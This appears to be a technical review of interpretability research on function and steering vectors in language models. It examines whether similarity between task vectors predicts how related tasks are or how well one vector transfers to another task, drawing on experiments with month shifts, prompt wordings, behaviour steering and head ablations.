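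Months make a harder test because shifts by different numbers of months form a circle. A shift by 3 turns March into June, and a shift by 12 is the same as no shift. In a 2026 experiment on Llama-3.2-3B, researchers extracted a vector for each of the 12 shifts, using both Todd's method and Hendel's. If the vectors also formed a circle, the distance between two of them would depend only on how far apart their shifts are around that circle, so the vectors for shifts of 1 and 11 would be equally close to the vector for 0.

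Neither method produced a circle. Vectors for different shifts differed 9–16 times as much as two versions of the same vector made from separate halves of the prompts, so noise isn't the reason. A component common to all 12 vectors accounted for 80–95% of them. If this refers to squared length, the vectors for two shifts that shared nothing else would have a cosine of 0.80–0.95, much like the first example in this section.

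The names of the months form a circle inside language models, but the shifts don't. One possible explanation is that text mentions the months about equally often but mentions some shifts much more than others. The next month and the previous month come up constantly, while a shift of seven months is rare. Shifts of 1, 2 and 11 also had the largest task-specific parts. This explanation would fit with the clean line for addition, where the model was trained only on the tasks. Llama-3.2-3B may also be bad at unusual shifts. Even with examples, its accuracy on its worst shift was 0.38.

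### Vectors for the wrong task

The month vectors also revealed a problem that affects every comparison of this kind. To find out how much the month names themselves contributed, the researchers extracted more vectors from prompts that used only some of the months. Those vectors passed three common checks:

- With the restricted examples in the prompt, the model could do the task, and on its worst shift it did better than with all 12 months.
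- Vectors from separate halves of the prompts had a cosine of at least 0.99, compared with 0.98 for the full set.
- Adding the vectors to zero-shot prompts helped. Even the worst set raised accuracy from 0.08 to 0.26.

Yet many of these vectors made the model answer with a month next to the one in the query, whatever the intended shift. The margin in the table is the share of correct answers minus the share of neighbouring months, averaged over shifts of 2 to 10. A margin of +1 would mean that the model always answered correctly, and −1 that it always gave a neighbouring month.

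| Months used in the examples | Different months per prompt | Few-shot accuracy on the worst shift | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 8.6 | 0.38 | +0.35 |
| Nine | 7.1 | 0.44 | +0.34 |
| January–June | 4.9 | 0.83 | −0.31 |
| July–December | 4.9 | 0.81 | −0.46 |
| January–April | 3.0 | 0.61 | −0.70 |
| September–December | 3.0 | 0.54 | −0.94 |

The vectors raise average accuracy to 0.26, but most shifts still fail. Without a vector, the model repeats the month it was given, which is correct only for a shift of 0, so its accuracy is 1/12, or 0.08. Vectors that worked only for shifts of 0, 1 and 11 would score 3/12, or 0.25.

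The "shift by 4" and "shift by 7" vectors from the September–December prompts both mostly produce neighbouring months. A high cosine between them might correctly show that they do the same thing, but it wouldn't show that the model treats shifting by 4 and shifting by 7 as related tasks. Before comparing two vectors, one has to check that each does the task it is named after, rather than a simpler task that often gives the same answer.

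The number of different months in a prompt seems to matter most, since every prompt had the same number of examples. None of the 672 combinations of layer and strength tried on the faulty vectors gave a positive margin. Baseline thresholds from random data were about 150 times too low on two tests and 100 times too high on another, compared with thresholds from shuffled real vectors.

These results come from one model and one family of tasks. They apply only to Todd's method, because Hendel's vectors failed to produce the intermediate shifts even with all 12 months. Even the best vectors, with a margin of +0.35, often failed to produce the intended task, so the absence of a circle is weak evidence about models that handle such shifts well.

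### Rated demands

Categories, human similarity judgements and arithmetic all describe how the rules are related. To test whether tasks with similar vectors also make similar demands, we would need to know what each task requires of whoever does it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) provides rubrics for rating these demands. Its scales cover abilities such as attention, abstraction, modelling other minds, spatial reasoning, and quantitative and logical reasoning, along with several kinds of knowledge. A few more cover things that make a question harder without being part of the ability, such as how long it takes and how hard the answer is to guess.

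The ratings for a question form its *demand profile*. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), the first version of the collection has 18 ratings for each of 16,108 questions, which come from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Averaging the profiles of a task's questions would give a profile for the task. One could then compare the similarity of each pair of tasks' profiles with the similarity of their vectors, much as representational similarity analysis compares two tables.

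Demand profiles may have a shared component too. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) asked 410 employees in six kinds of occupation how important various capabilities were to their work. The profiles of different activities shared a common core. The employees rated relative importance rather than how much of each capability a task requires, but demand ratings could easily show the same pattern. If they do, the average profile would need to be subtracted, just like the average vector.

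The method is also somewhat circular, because language models apply the rubrics to the questions. Prunty and colleagues argue that this matters less than it might seem, since human experts write the rubrics. When comparing profiles with vectors, it would be sensible to take the ratings and the vectors from different models. Otherwise both tables could reflect which questions the same model treats as similar.

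Demand profiles have already improved models' answers. *Cognitive Demand Steering for Adaptive Meta-Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Scoville, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has a model rate each problem from 0 to 5 on 16 scales and select the four highest. As the model works through the problem, the system estimates which demands remain and adds written advice for them to the prompt. Averaged over three models and six benchmarks, this improved accuracy by 21.9% over asking directly and by 9% over ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The method provides no evidence about vectors because, despite the word "steering" in the title, it adds text to the prompt and doesn't edit activations.

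A more basic difficulty is that tasks with different rules can make the same demands. Giving an antonym and giving a synonym both require little more than a good vocabulary, so their demand profiles should be nearly identical. But their function vectors have to differ, because one must make the model answer "clean" with "dirty" and the other with "spotless". For simple rules like these, we shouldn't expect vectors to match demand profiles very closely, and a poor match wouldn't mean the vectors had failed.

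### Correlated performance

Another way to estimate shared demands is to look at which models do well on which tasks. If two tasks need the same abilities, models that are good at one should tend to be good at the other. This method requires no ratings, and researchers already have scores for many models. But good models tend to be good at nearly everything, so scores on two tasks can correlate even when the tasks need different abilities.

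Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild*, compared the scores of 32 models on 89 benchmarks and found that almost all the correlations were high, especially between benchmarks from the same family or with the same question format. For example, scores on MMLU's history questions correlated more strongly with scores on MMLU's chemistry questions than with scores on another history benchmark. Format has a similar effect on function vectors. If someone did find that vector similarity matched performance correlations, both might just reflect whether the tasks were multiple choice.

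Part of the high correlation comes from model size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.64 between the subtasks of a reasoning benchmark. Subtracting the score expected from each model's number of parameters lowered the average to 0.48 and left a few pairs of subtasks with slightly negative correlations. This again removes a shared component, but size is probably not the only one, since two models of the same size can differ in the amount and quality of their training.

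Wu and colleagues try to avoid these problems with benchmark signatures, which are based on *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts a piece of text. For each benchmark, they search ordinary text for a small set of words whose perplexity across the 32 models best predicts the models' scores. Two benchmarks overlap if the same models predict both sets of words well. The average correlation between signatures was 0.285 for benchmarks with the same function and 0.105 for those with different functions, with 0.21 between maths and logic. Question format no longer had a significant effect. With only 32 models and billions of words to choose from, some words will predict any benchmark by chance, although they report that the method passed a check for this on unseen models. The signatures may be a better criterion than raw scores, but they are harder to interpret, as the words selected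 for logic benchmarks had little to do with logic.

Performance may not follow any familiar set of abilities. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 54 models on text versions of 13 psychological tasks, which they sorted into five groups, such as working memory and social reasoning. A single dimension accounted for 39% of the variation in scores and had a correlation of 0.80 with the logarithm of model size. They then tried to predict a model family's score on one task from its other scores. Adding information about tasks in the same group reduced the error by 3%, which was not reliably different from zero. In a shuffled-label control, about 15% of the 600,600 ways to sort the tasks into groups of those sizes did at least as well as the psychological groups.

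This seems to conflict with the brain-network study, where human categories matched the neurons that models use, but the two studies measured different things and used different categories. Language and formal reasoning are broad domains, whereas working memory and cognitive control are narrower concepts from laboratory tests. These concepts may lose their meaning when a model can reread the whole list it is supposed to remember. Hou and colleagues also note that the lack of a reliable advantage doesn't show that the groups are no better than random ones. Still, tasks can apparently use the same parts of each model without having closely linked scores across models, and a vector comparison could agree with one of these measures but not the other.

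No published study appears to have tested whether tasks with similar vectors also have similar demand ratings or scores that correlate across models. Such a test looks feasible, because RepBench supplies vectors for many categories of benchmark questions and a model could rate the same questions with the existing rubrics. RepBench's results show that the analysis would need to control for shared vocabulary.

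Choosing the tasks would be harder. The simple rules that a single vector can represent demand nearly the same things, while tasks that differ a lot, such as proving a theorem and summarising a report, are mostly too complex for one vector. The most promising tasks are probably in between, such as classifying texts by topic, sentiment or logical consistency, which require noticeably different things from a reader.

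## Whether similarity predicts transfer

Researchers can also test vector similarity without an outside measure of how related two tasks are. If two vectors are similar, one should work in place of the other, and if two tasks depend on the same heads, removing those heads should damage both. An effect that carries over like this is called *transfer*. In most tests, similarity predicts transfer only weakly, and in the largest it barely predicts it at all. But the largest test compared different wordings of the same task, so it is weak evidence about different tasks.

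### One task in eight wordings

Nadaf's comparison of steering with the logit lens was also a study of transfer. Each of the 12 tasks had eight wordings, two in each of four styles. The antonym task included these:

| Style | Wording, with {X} as the query |
|---|---|
| Natural | The opposite of {X} is |
| Symbolic | antonym({X}) = |
| Question | What is the antonym of {X}? |
| Formal | Antonym relation: {X} maps to |

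Nadaf made a vector from each wording and added it to zero-shot prompts in the other seven. That gives 8 × 7 = 56 ordered pairs per task, 672 per model and 4,032 over the six models. Average accuracies on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B included:

| Task | No vector | Vector, own wording | Vector, other wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Plural | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
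| Past tense | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Country to capital | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| English to Spanish | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Upper case | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.35 |

Most vectors worked nearly as well on other wordings as on the wording they came from. Capitals are the clearest case, because the model rarely gave the right answer without a vector. For Spanish, a vector from another wording added only about ten points to the model's score without one. The style of the wording made no significant difference on any model.

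### How pooling tasks can create a correlation

In an earlier study of three tasks on Llama-3.1-8B, Nadaf found a correlation of −0.572 between the cosine similarity of two vectors and how well one worked on the other's wording. Taken at face value, this means that more similar vectors tend to transfer worse.

Mixing tasks can produce such a result even if it is true of none of them. Suppose that vectors for task A work and vectors for task B don't, and that there are three pairs of wordings for each (the numbers are invented):

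| Task | Cosine | Transfer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| A | 0.3 | 0.70 |
| A | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.01 |

The correlation is +0.5 within each task but −0.91 over all six pairs. The pooled correlation is negative only because the task with the more similar vectors is also the one where the vectors fail. This is Simpson's paradox, in which an association "emerges, disappears or reverses" when one divides a population into subpopulations (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Simpson's Paradox*, 2021).

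The real data had the same structure. In the base model, antonym vectors scored 0.57 on their own wordings, while vectors for capitalising a word scored 0.00 and vectors for flipping a sentence's sentiment scored 0.02. The two low-scoring tasks had higher cosines than the antonym task. Within each of the three tasks, the correlations were −0.15, −0.10 and +0.25, so the strong negative relation disappeared but didn't consistently become positive.

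Nadaf suggests that the failed vectors looked alike because they mostly encoded formatting that the wordings shared. That fits the arithmetic, since vectors with a common component have higher cosines when their task-specific parts are weak. With new wordings, capitalisation vectors reached 0.41 on the same model, so the failures weren't inherent to the tasks.

### What remains with more tasks

With 12 tasks, the strong negative correlation was gone. The pooled correlation ranged from −0.199 on the base Mistral model to +0.126 on the instruction-tuned Gemma model. To find out whether cosine helps once one knows the task, Nadaf fitted a regression of the form

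$$\text{accuracy} = a + b \cdot (\text{task average}) + c \cdot (\text{cosine})$$

The task average alone explained 40–59% of the variance, and adding cosine raised this by at most 0.011.

An increase this small doesn't automatically mean a weak relation. In the invented example, cosine adds only 0.006, because the task already explains 96% of the variance. A fairer measure compares the increase with what the task leaves unexplained. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, where the increase was largest, this gives

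$$r_{\text{partial}} = \sqrt{\frac{\Delta R^2}{1 - R^2_{\text{task}}}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.011}{1 - 0.512}} \approx 0.15$$

So the relation was weak on this measure too, but there are two reasons to think that the study underestimates it.

The analysis still pools layers. Each model has 10,752 to 14,112 data points because the 672 pairs are counted once at each of 16 or 21 layers. Vectors work at some layers and fail at others whatever their cosine, so pooling layers can hide a relation between similarity and transfer, just as pooling tasks can create one. The three-task study did split its base-model results by both task and layer. Of the 48 combinations, nine showed a significant positive correlation and one a significant negative correlation. Chance would produce about one of each, so there may be a weak positive relation at some layers.

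The other reason is that the cosines covered a narrow range, and a predictor that varies so little can't predict much. Nadaf's counts imply that 59–90% of the data points, depending on the model, had a cosine above 0.80. Part of this similarity probably arises because all the vectors include the effect of having examples in the prompt. A stronger test would subtract the average vector over tasks and repeat the analysis at each task's best layer.

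Nadaf also points out that between 35% and 78% of the high-cosine cases had a transfer accuracy below 0.40. These percentages overstate the case against cosine similarity, because they include poor layers and tasks whose vectors barely work on their own wording. After the three-task study, Nadaf recommended leaving out tasks with an accuracy below 0.50. The larger study used a threshold of 0.10, and the percentages include even the tasks that fell below it.

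### Does a good vector transfer well?

A vector's performance on its own wording predicted transfer much better than similarity did, with correlations of 0.80–0.93 across the six models. Nadaf concludes that most failures to transfer come from weak vectors, not from a mismatch between wordings.

That is plausible, but the comparison with cosine isn't fair, because the 0.80–0.93 figures are for whole models and lack the correction for task that Nadaf applied to cosine. Forming plurals is easy and reversing a word is hard, whatever the wording, which would produce a high correlation even if the quality of individual vectors made no difference within a task. Calculating the correlation separately for each task would show how much of it remains.

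The accuracies for plurals suggest that a low score sometimes comes from the wording of the prompt. On base Llama, six of the eight vectors scored 1.00 on their own wording, and the other two scored 0.60 and 0.16. The average was 0.845 on their own wordings and 0.887 on other wordings. Since the first six couldn't improve on 1.00, at least one of the other two must have scored higher on other wordings than on its own. The wording that gave 0.16, "{X} in plural form is", may be a poor prompt.

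### Different wordings and different formats

Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors for the same relation are nearly perpendicular between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. This need not conflict with the good transfer between Nadaf's wordings, which differ much less than those formats do. All eight antonym wordings call for "cold" in response to "hot", whereas in Opiełka's formats the answer could also be "froid" or a letter in brackets. A vector that contains both "antonym" and "answer with one English word" will suit all of Nadaf's prompts, but one that contains "antonym" and "answer with a letter" will interfere with answering an open-ended prompt.

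Since every wording also contains a keyword that points to the task, the vector may work just by getting the model to answer immediately with one word. Base Llama named the right capital only 8% of the time without examples and 84% of the time with five, so it knew most of the capitals but didn't give them in the expected form. A simple control would be to add the plural vector to "The opposite of hot is". If the model then answered "cold", much of the transfer between wordings would be due to the answer format and not the task. None of the 4,032 pairs tests this, because both wordings in a pair belong to the same task.

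The two studies are therefore compatible. Nadaf's vectors mostly had high cosines and worked across small changes of wording. Opiełka's had cosines near zero across a large change of format, and patching one format's head outputs into another helped much less in some directions than in others. Together, the studies suggest that a large drop in similarity can be a warning sign of poor transfer, while small differences between similar vectors are uninformative. The comparison is rough because the studies used different kinds of vector.

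Transfer often works better in one direction than the other, as Opiełka's patches between formats showed. Cosine similarity can't predict this difference, whichever tasks or layers are chosen, because it is the same in both directions. Vectors with low similarity can also have the same effect. Nadaf cites work by Goldman-Wetzler and Turner, who found more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors that all produced the same behaviour.

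### Steering one behaviour with another's vector

Comparing vectors for different tasks or behaviours is closer to what the idea of a capability vector requires. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, did this for seven behaviours in four chat models with 7–8 billion parameters. They included sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), refusal and hallucination. Each vector was the mean difference between activations for answers that show the behaviour and answers that show its opposite. Raj then steered with the vector for behaviour $i$ and measured behaviour $j$:

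$$T_{i \to j} = B_j^{(i)} - B_j$$

Here $B_j$ is the average probability the model gives to answers that show behaviour $j$, and $B_j^{(i)}$ is the same average with the vector for $i$ added. The steering strength was always 20% of the typical length of the residual stream. The 42 ordered pairs of behaviours, seven depths and four models gave 1,176 measurements.

Cosine similarity had a rank correlation of 0.29 with transfer, and the correlation was positive in all four models. Raj checked whether this was luck by shuffling the behaviours' names in all 5,040 possible ways, and only the true names gave a correlation that high. This is a better test than Nadaf's significance levels, which treat repeated measurements of the same few vectors as independent.

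When Raj ignored the signs of both numbers, the correlation fell to 0.04. So cosine helps somewhat in predicting whether a vector will push another behaviour up or down, but hardly at all in predicting how far. Pooling the depths may have lowered this correlation, because the average effect was about 3.6 percentage points at the most sensitive depth and 0.6–1.6 at the others, and differences in cosine are unlikely to explain that gap. The effects are also so small that noise could hide much of the relation.

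*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* reports a similar result for models that generate both text and images. Vectors for a contrast such as happy versus sad can be made from either medium and used to steer the other. Across 63 combinations of model, concept and layer range, the cosine similarity between the text and image vectors had a rank correlation of 0.38 with how well they transferred, and a Pearson correlation of 0.22.

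In robotics, *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) describes a method that suppresses the activation patterns typical of failed attempts. Using patterns from one task sometimes helped a robot with another. The improvement correlated with the overlap between the two tasks' failure patterns, at 0.30 on one benchmark and 0.49 on another. Activations from successful attempts were about equally similar across all the tasks, so their similarity did not predict transfer, although a component shared by every task can still contribute to success.

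### Moving a whole set of examples

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, tested transfer between tasks more like the antonym task. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct a prompt for one task and replaced the activations at every token of the prompt's examples with averages from a second task's examples. A transfer succeeded if the model then did the second task. Of the 56 ordered pairs of the eight tasks, only seven reached a success rate of 50%. Success correlated at 0.31 with the similarity of the tasks' activations and at −0.05 with the tasks' surface similarity.

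The format of the answer strongly affected transfer. Activations never transferred between writing a word in capitals and writing it in capitals with a full stop. But when the task was to judge sentiment, they transferred in 95–100% of cases between prompts that used the labels "positive" and "negative" and prompts that used "good" and "bad".

These results are fragile because most pairs were tested on only ten inputs. Some of the successes may also be artefacts. For example, activations from the upper-case task transferred perfectly to prompts about doubling numbers, but digits have no capitals, so a model that just copied the number would have counted as a success. The claim in the paper's title doesn't contradict Hendel's results, because Cheng and Zhang replaced activations at single positions before the final token, while Hendel and colleagues inserted their vectors at the final token.

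The correlations from all these studies are similar in size, apart from Nadaf's:

| Study | What it compares | Correlation with transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Nadaf | Vectors from different wordings of one task | −0.20 to +0.13 |
| Raj | Vectors for different behaviours | 0.29 |
| *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* | Text and image vectors for one concept | 0.38 |
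| Cheng and Zhang | Activations for different simple tasks | 0.31 |
| *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* | Failure patterns of different robot tasks | 0.30 and 0.49 |

The table mixes rank and ordinary correlations, and the studies define transfer differently. Still, a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9% of the variation, which is too little to predict whether a particular vector will work on a particular task.

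Similarity may be more useful for telling very different cases apart. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) finds a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones on one benchmark, then uses it to choose answers on another, without steering the model. These directions transferred among factual benchmarks, where they were aligned with each other. On HellaSwag, where the cosines predicted failure or reversal, using a direction from another benchmark lowered accuracy by 11–27 points in all three models.

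Even there, the quality of the source questions could matter more than their similarity to the target task. On MMLU, a direction from the science benchmark ARC worked better than one from MMLU's own validation questions. The paper attributes this to ARC's cleaner training questions, as MMLU has only 10–30 validation questions per subject.

### Removing one task's heads

A similar test for head sets is to remove the heads that matter to one task and measure the damage to another. Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues ran this test in *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, using eight tasks that involve finding a fact in a company's annual filing. For each task, they ranked *retrieval heads*, which find relevant information in a long text. They then switched off the top heads for one task and measured accuracy on all eight, in three models with 7–8 billion parameters.

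The damage spread broadly across tasks in every model. Restoring the selected heads' original outputs recovered much or nearly all of the lost log-probability, while restoring random or low-ranked heads didn't. The selected heads therefore carry information about the answer, but they aren't specific to one of the eight tasks.

Anand and colleagues also compared results across models. The tasks whose heads did the most damage when removed were mostly not the same from one model to another, with an $R^2$ of 0.02–0.15 after adjusting for the number of heads removed. The tasks that were most affected were more consistent across models, with an $R^2$ of 0.18–0.59, so some tasks seem to be fragile whichever retrieval heads one removes. A fragile task will look related to every other task in such a table. Subtracting each task's average damage before judging relatedness would help, for the same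 reason that subtracting the average vector does.

All eight tasks make similar demands, so widespread damage may be what similarity predicts. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024) covers a more varied set. It gives every head a retrieval score on each task, then compares tasks by the cosine between their lists of scores. Most real tasks had a cosine above 0.66 with artificial versions of themselves. Question answering had a much lower cosine with finding citations for a summary, and a lower one still with finding the insights that belong in a summary. Repeating Anand's ablations on these tasks would show whether damage falls as head similarity falls.

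Overlap between tasks also depends on how one ranks the heads. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) compared the query-focused ranking, which Anand and colleagues also used, with an older one. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two top-32 lists shared only eight heads. Removing the query-focused heads almost eliminated the model's ability to find a fact hidden in a long text, while removing those on the older list did much less harm.

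The evidence that shared components predict shared damage is stronger for broader domains, as in the brain-network study by Han, Andreas and colleagues. Overlap was a useful guide to broad groups of tasks in that study, but this doesn't show that overlap can rank the tasks within a group.

### Similarity as transfer during training

Task similarity can be defined by transfer rather than tested as a predictor of it. Weber, Bruni and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability of Language Models via Task Spaces*, fine-tuned a model on one task at a time and measured the change on every other task. The resulting table is a *task space*. If training on task A improves performance on task B, the two tasks count as similar for that model, and if it worsens performance on B, they conflict.

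Each of the 67 tasks covered one point of English grammar. In one task, "anything" is acceptable in "John did not see anything" but not in "John did see anything". A related task covers "anything" after "if", as in "If John sees anything, he will be surprised". A model could learn separately that "not" and "if" allow "anything", or it could learn a general rule that covers both. If it learned the general rule, training on one task should improve its performance on the other.

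Training on ordinary sentences would teach many points of grammar at once. Weber and colleagues therefore calculated the gradient for the correct sentences, $g^+$, and for the matching incorrect ones, $g^-$, and trained on the difference:

$$g^{\Delta} = g^+ - g^-$$

What the paired sentences have in common should largely cancel out. They updated only the weights where this difference was large, about 5% of the total. They then compared the tasks' gradients to see which measure best predicted transfer. In the largest of their three models, the correlations were:

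| Measure | Correlation with transfer |
|---|---|
| Overlap in the weights that two tasks change | 0.39 |
| Cosine similarity of their gradients | 0.69 |
| The two multiplied together | 0.46 |
| Overlap in vocabulary | 0.16 |

The cosine of the gradients gave about the same result in the two smaller models. Using the same weights matters less than changing them in the same direction. Similarly, two tasks can share heads but need different outputs from them. All three models were small by current standards, at 27 to 203 million parameters, and grammar is only one kind of task, so the 0.7 figure may not hold for arithmetic or reading comprehension in a large model.

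There is a mathematical reason why cosine does so much better here than it does for steering vectors. If $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients of the errors on two tasks, a small training step of size $\eta$ on task A changes the error on task B by

$$L_B(\theta - \eta g_A) - L_B(\theta) \approx -\eta \; g_A \cdot g_B$$

The dot product is the cosine multiplied by the two gradients' lengths, so for small steps, the angle between the gradients determines whether training on A helps B. We should therefore expect a high correlation.

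Steering has an equivalent formula, but it doesn't contain task B's vector. If $s_B(h)$ is the model's score on task B when the activation is $h$, then adding a small vector $v_A$ changes the score by

$$s_B(h + v_A) - s_B(h) \approx v_A \cdot \nabla_h s_B$$

Transfer from A to B depends on whether $v_A$ points in a direction that improves B. The cosine between $v_A$ and $v_B$ is only an indirect guide to this, because $v_B$ needn't be the direction that improves B fastest. The gradient version can also differ between steering A with B's vector and steering B with A's, as real transfer does. It is an approximation that could fail at the steering strengths researchers normally use, but testing it against cosine on Raj's 1,176 measurements would be straightforward.
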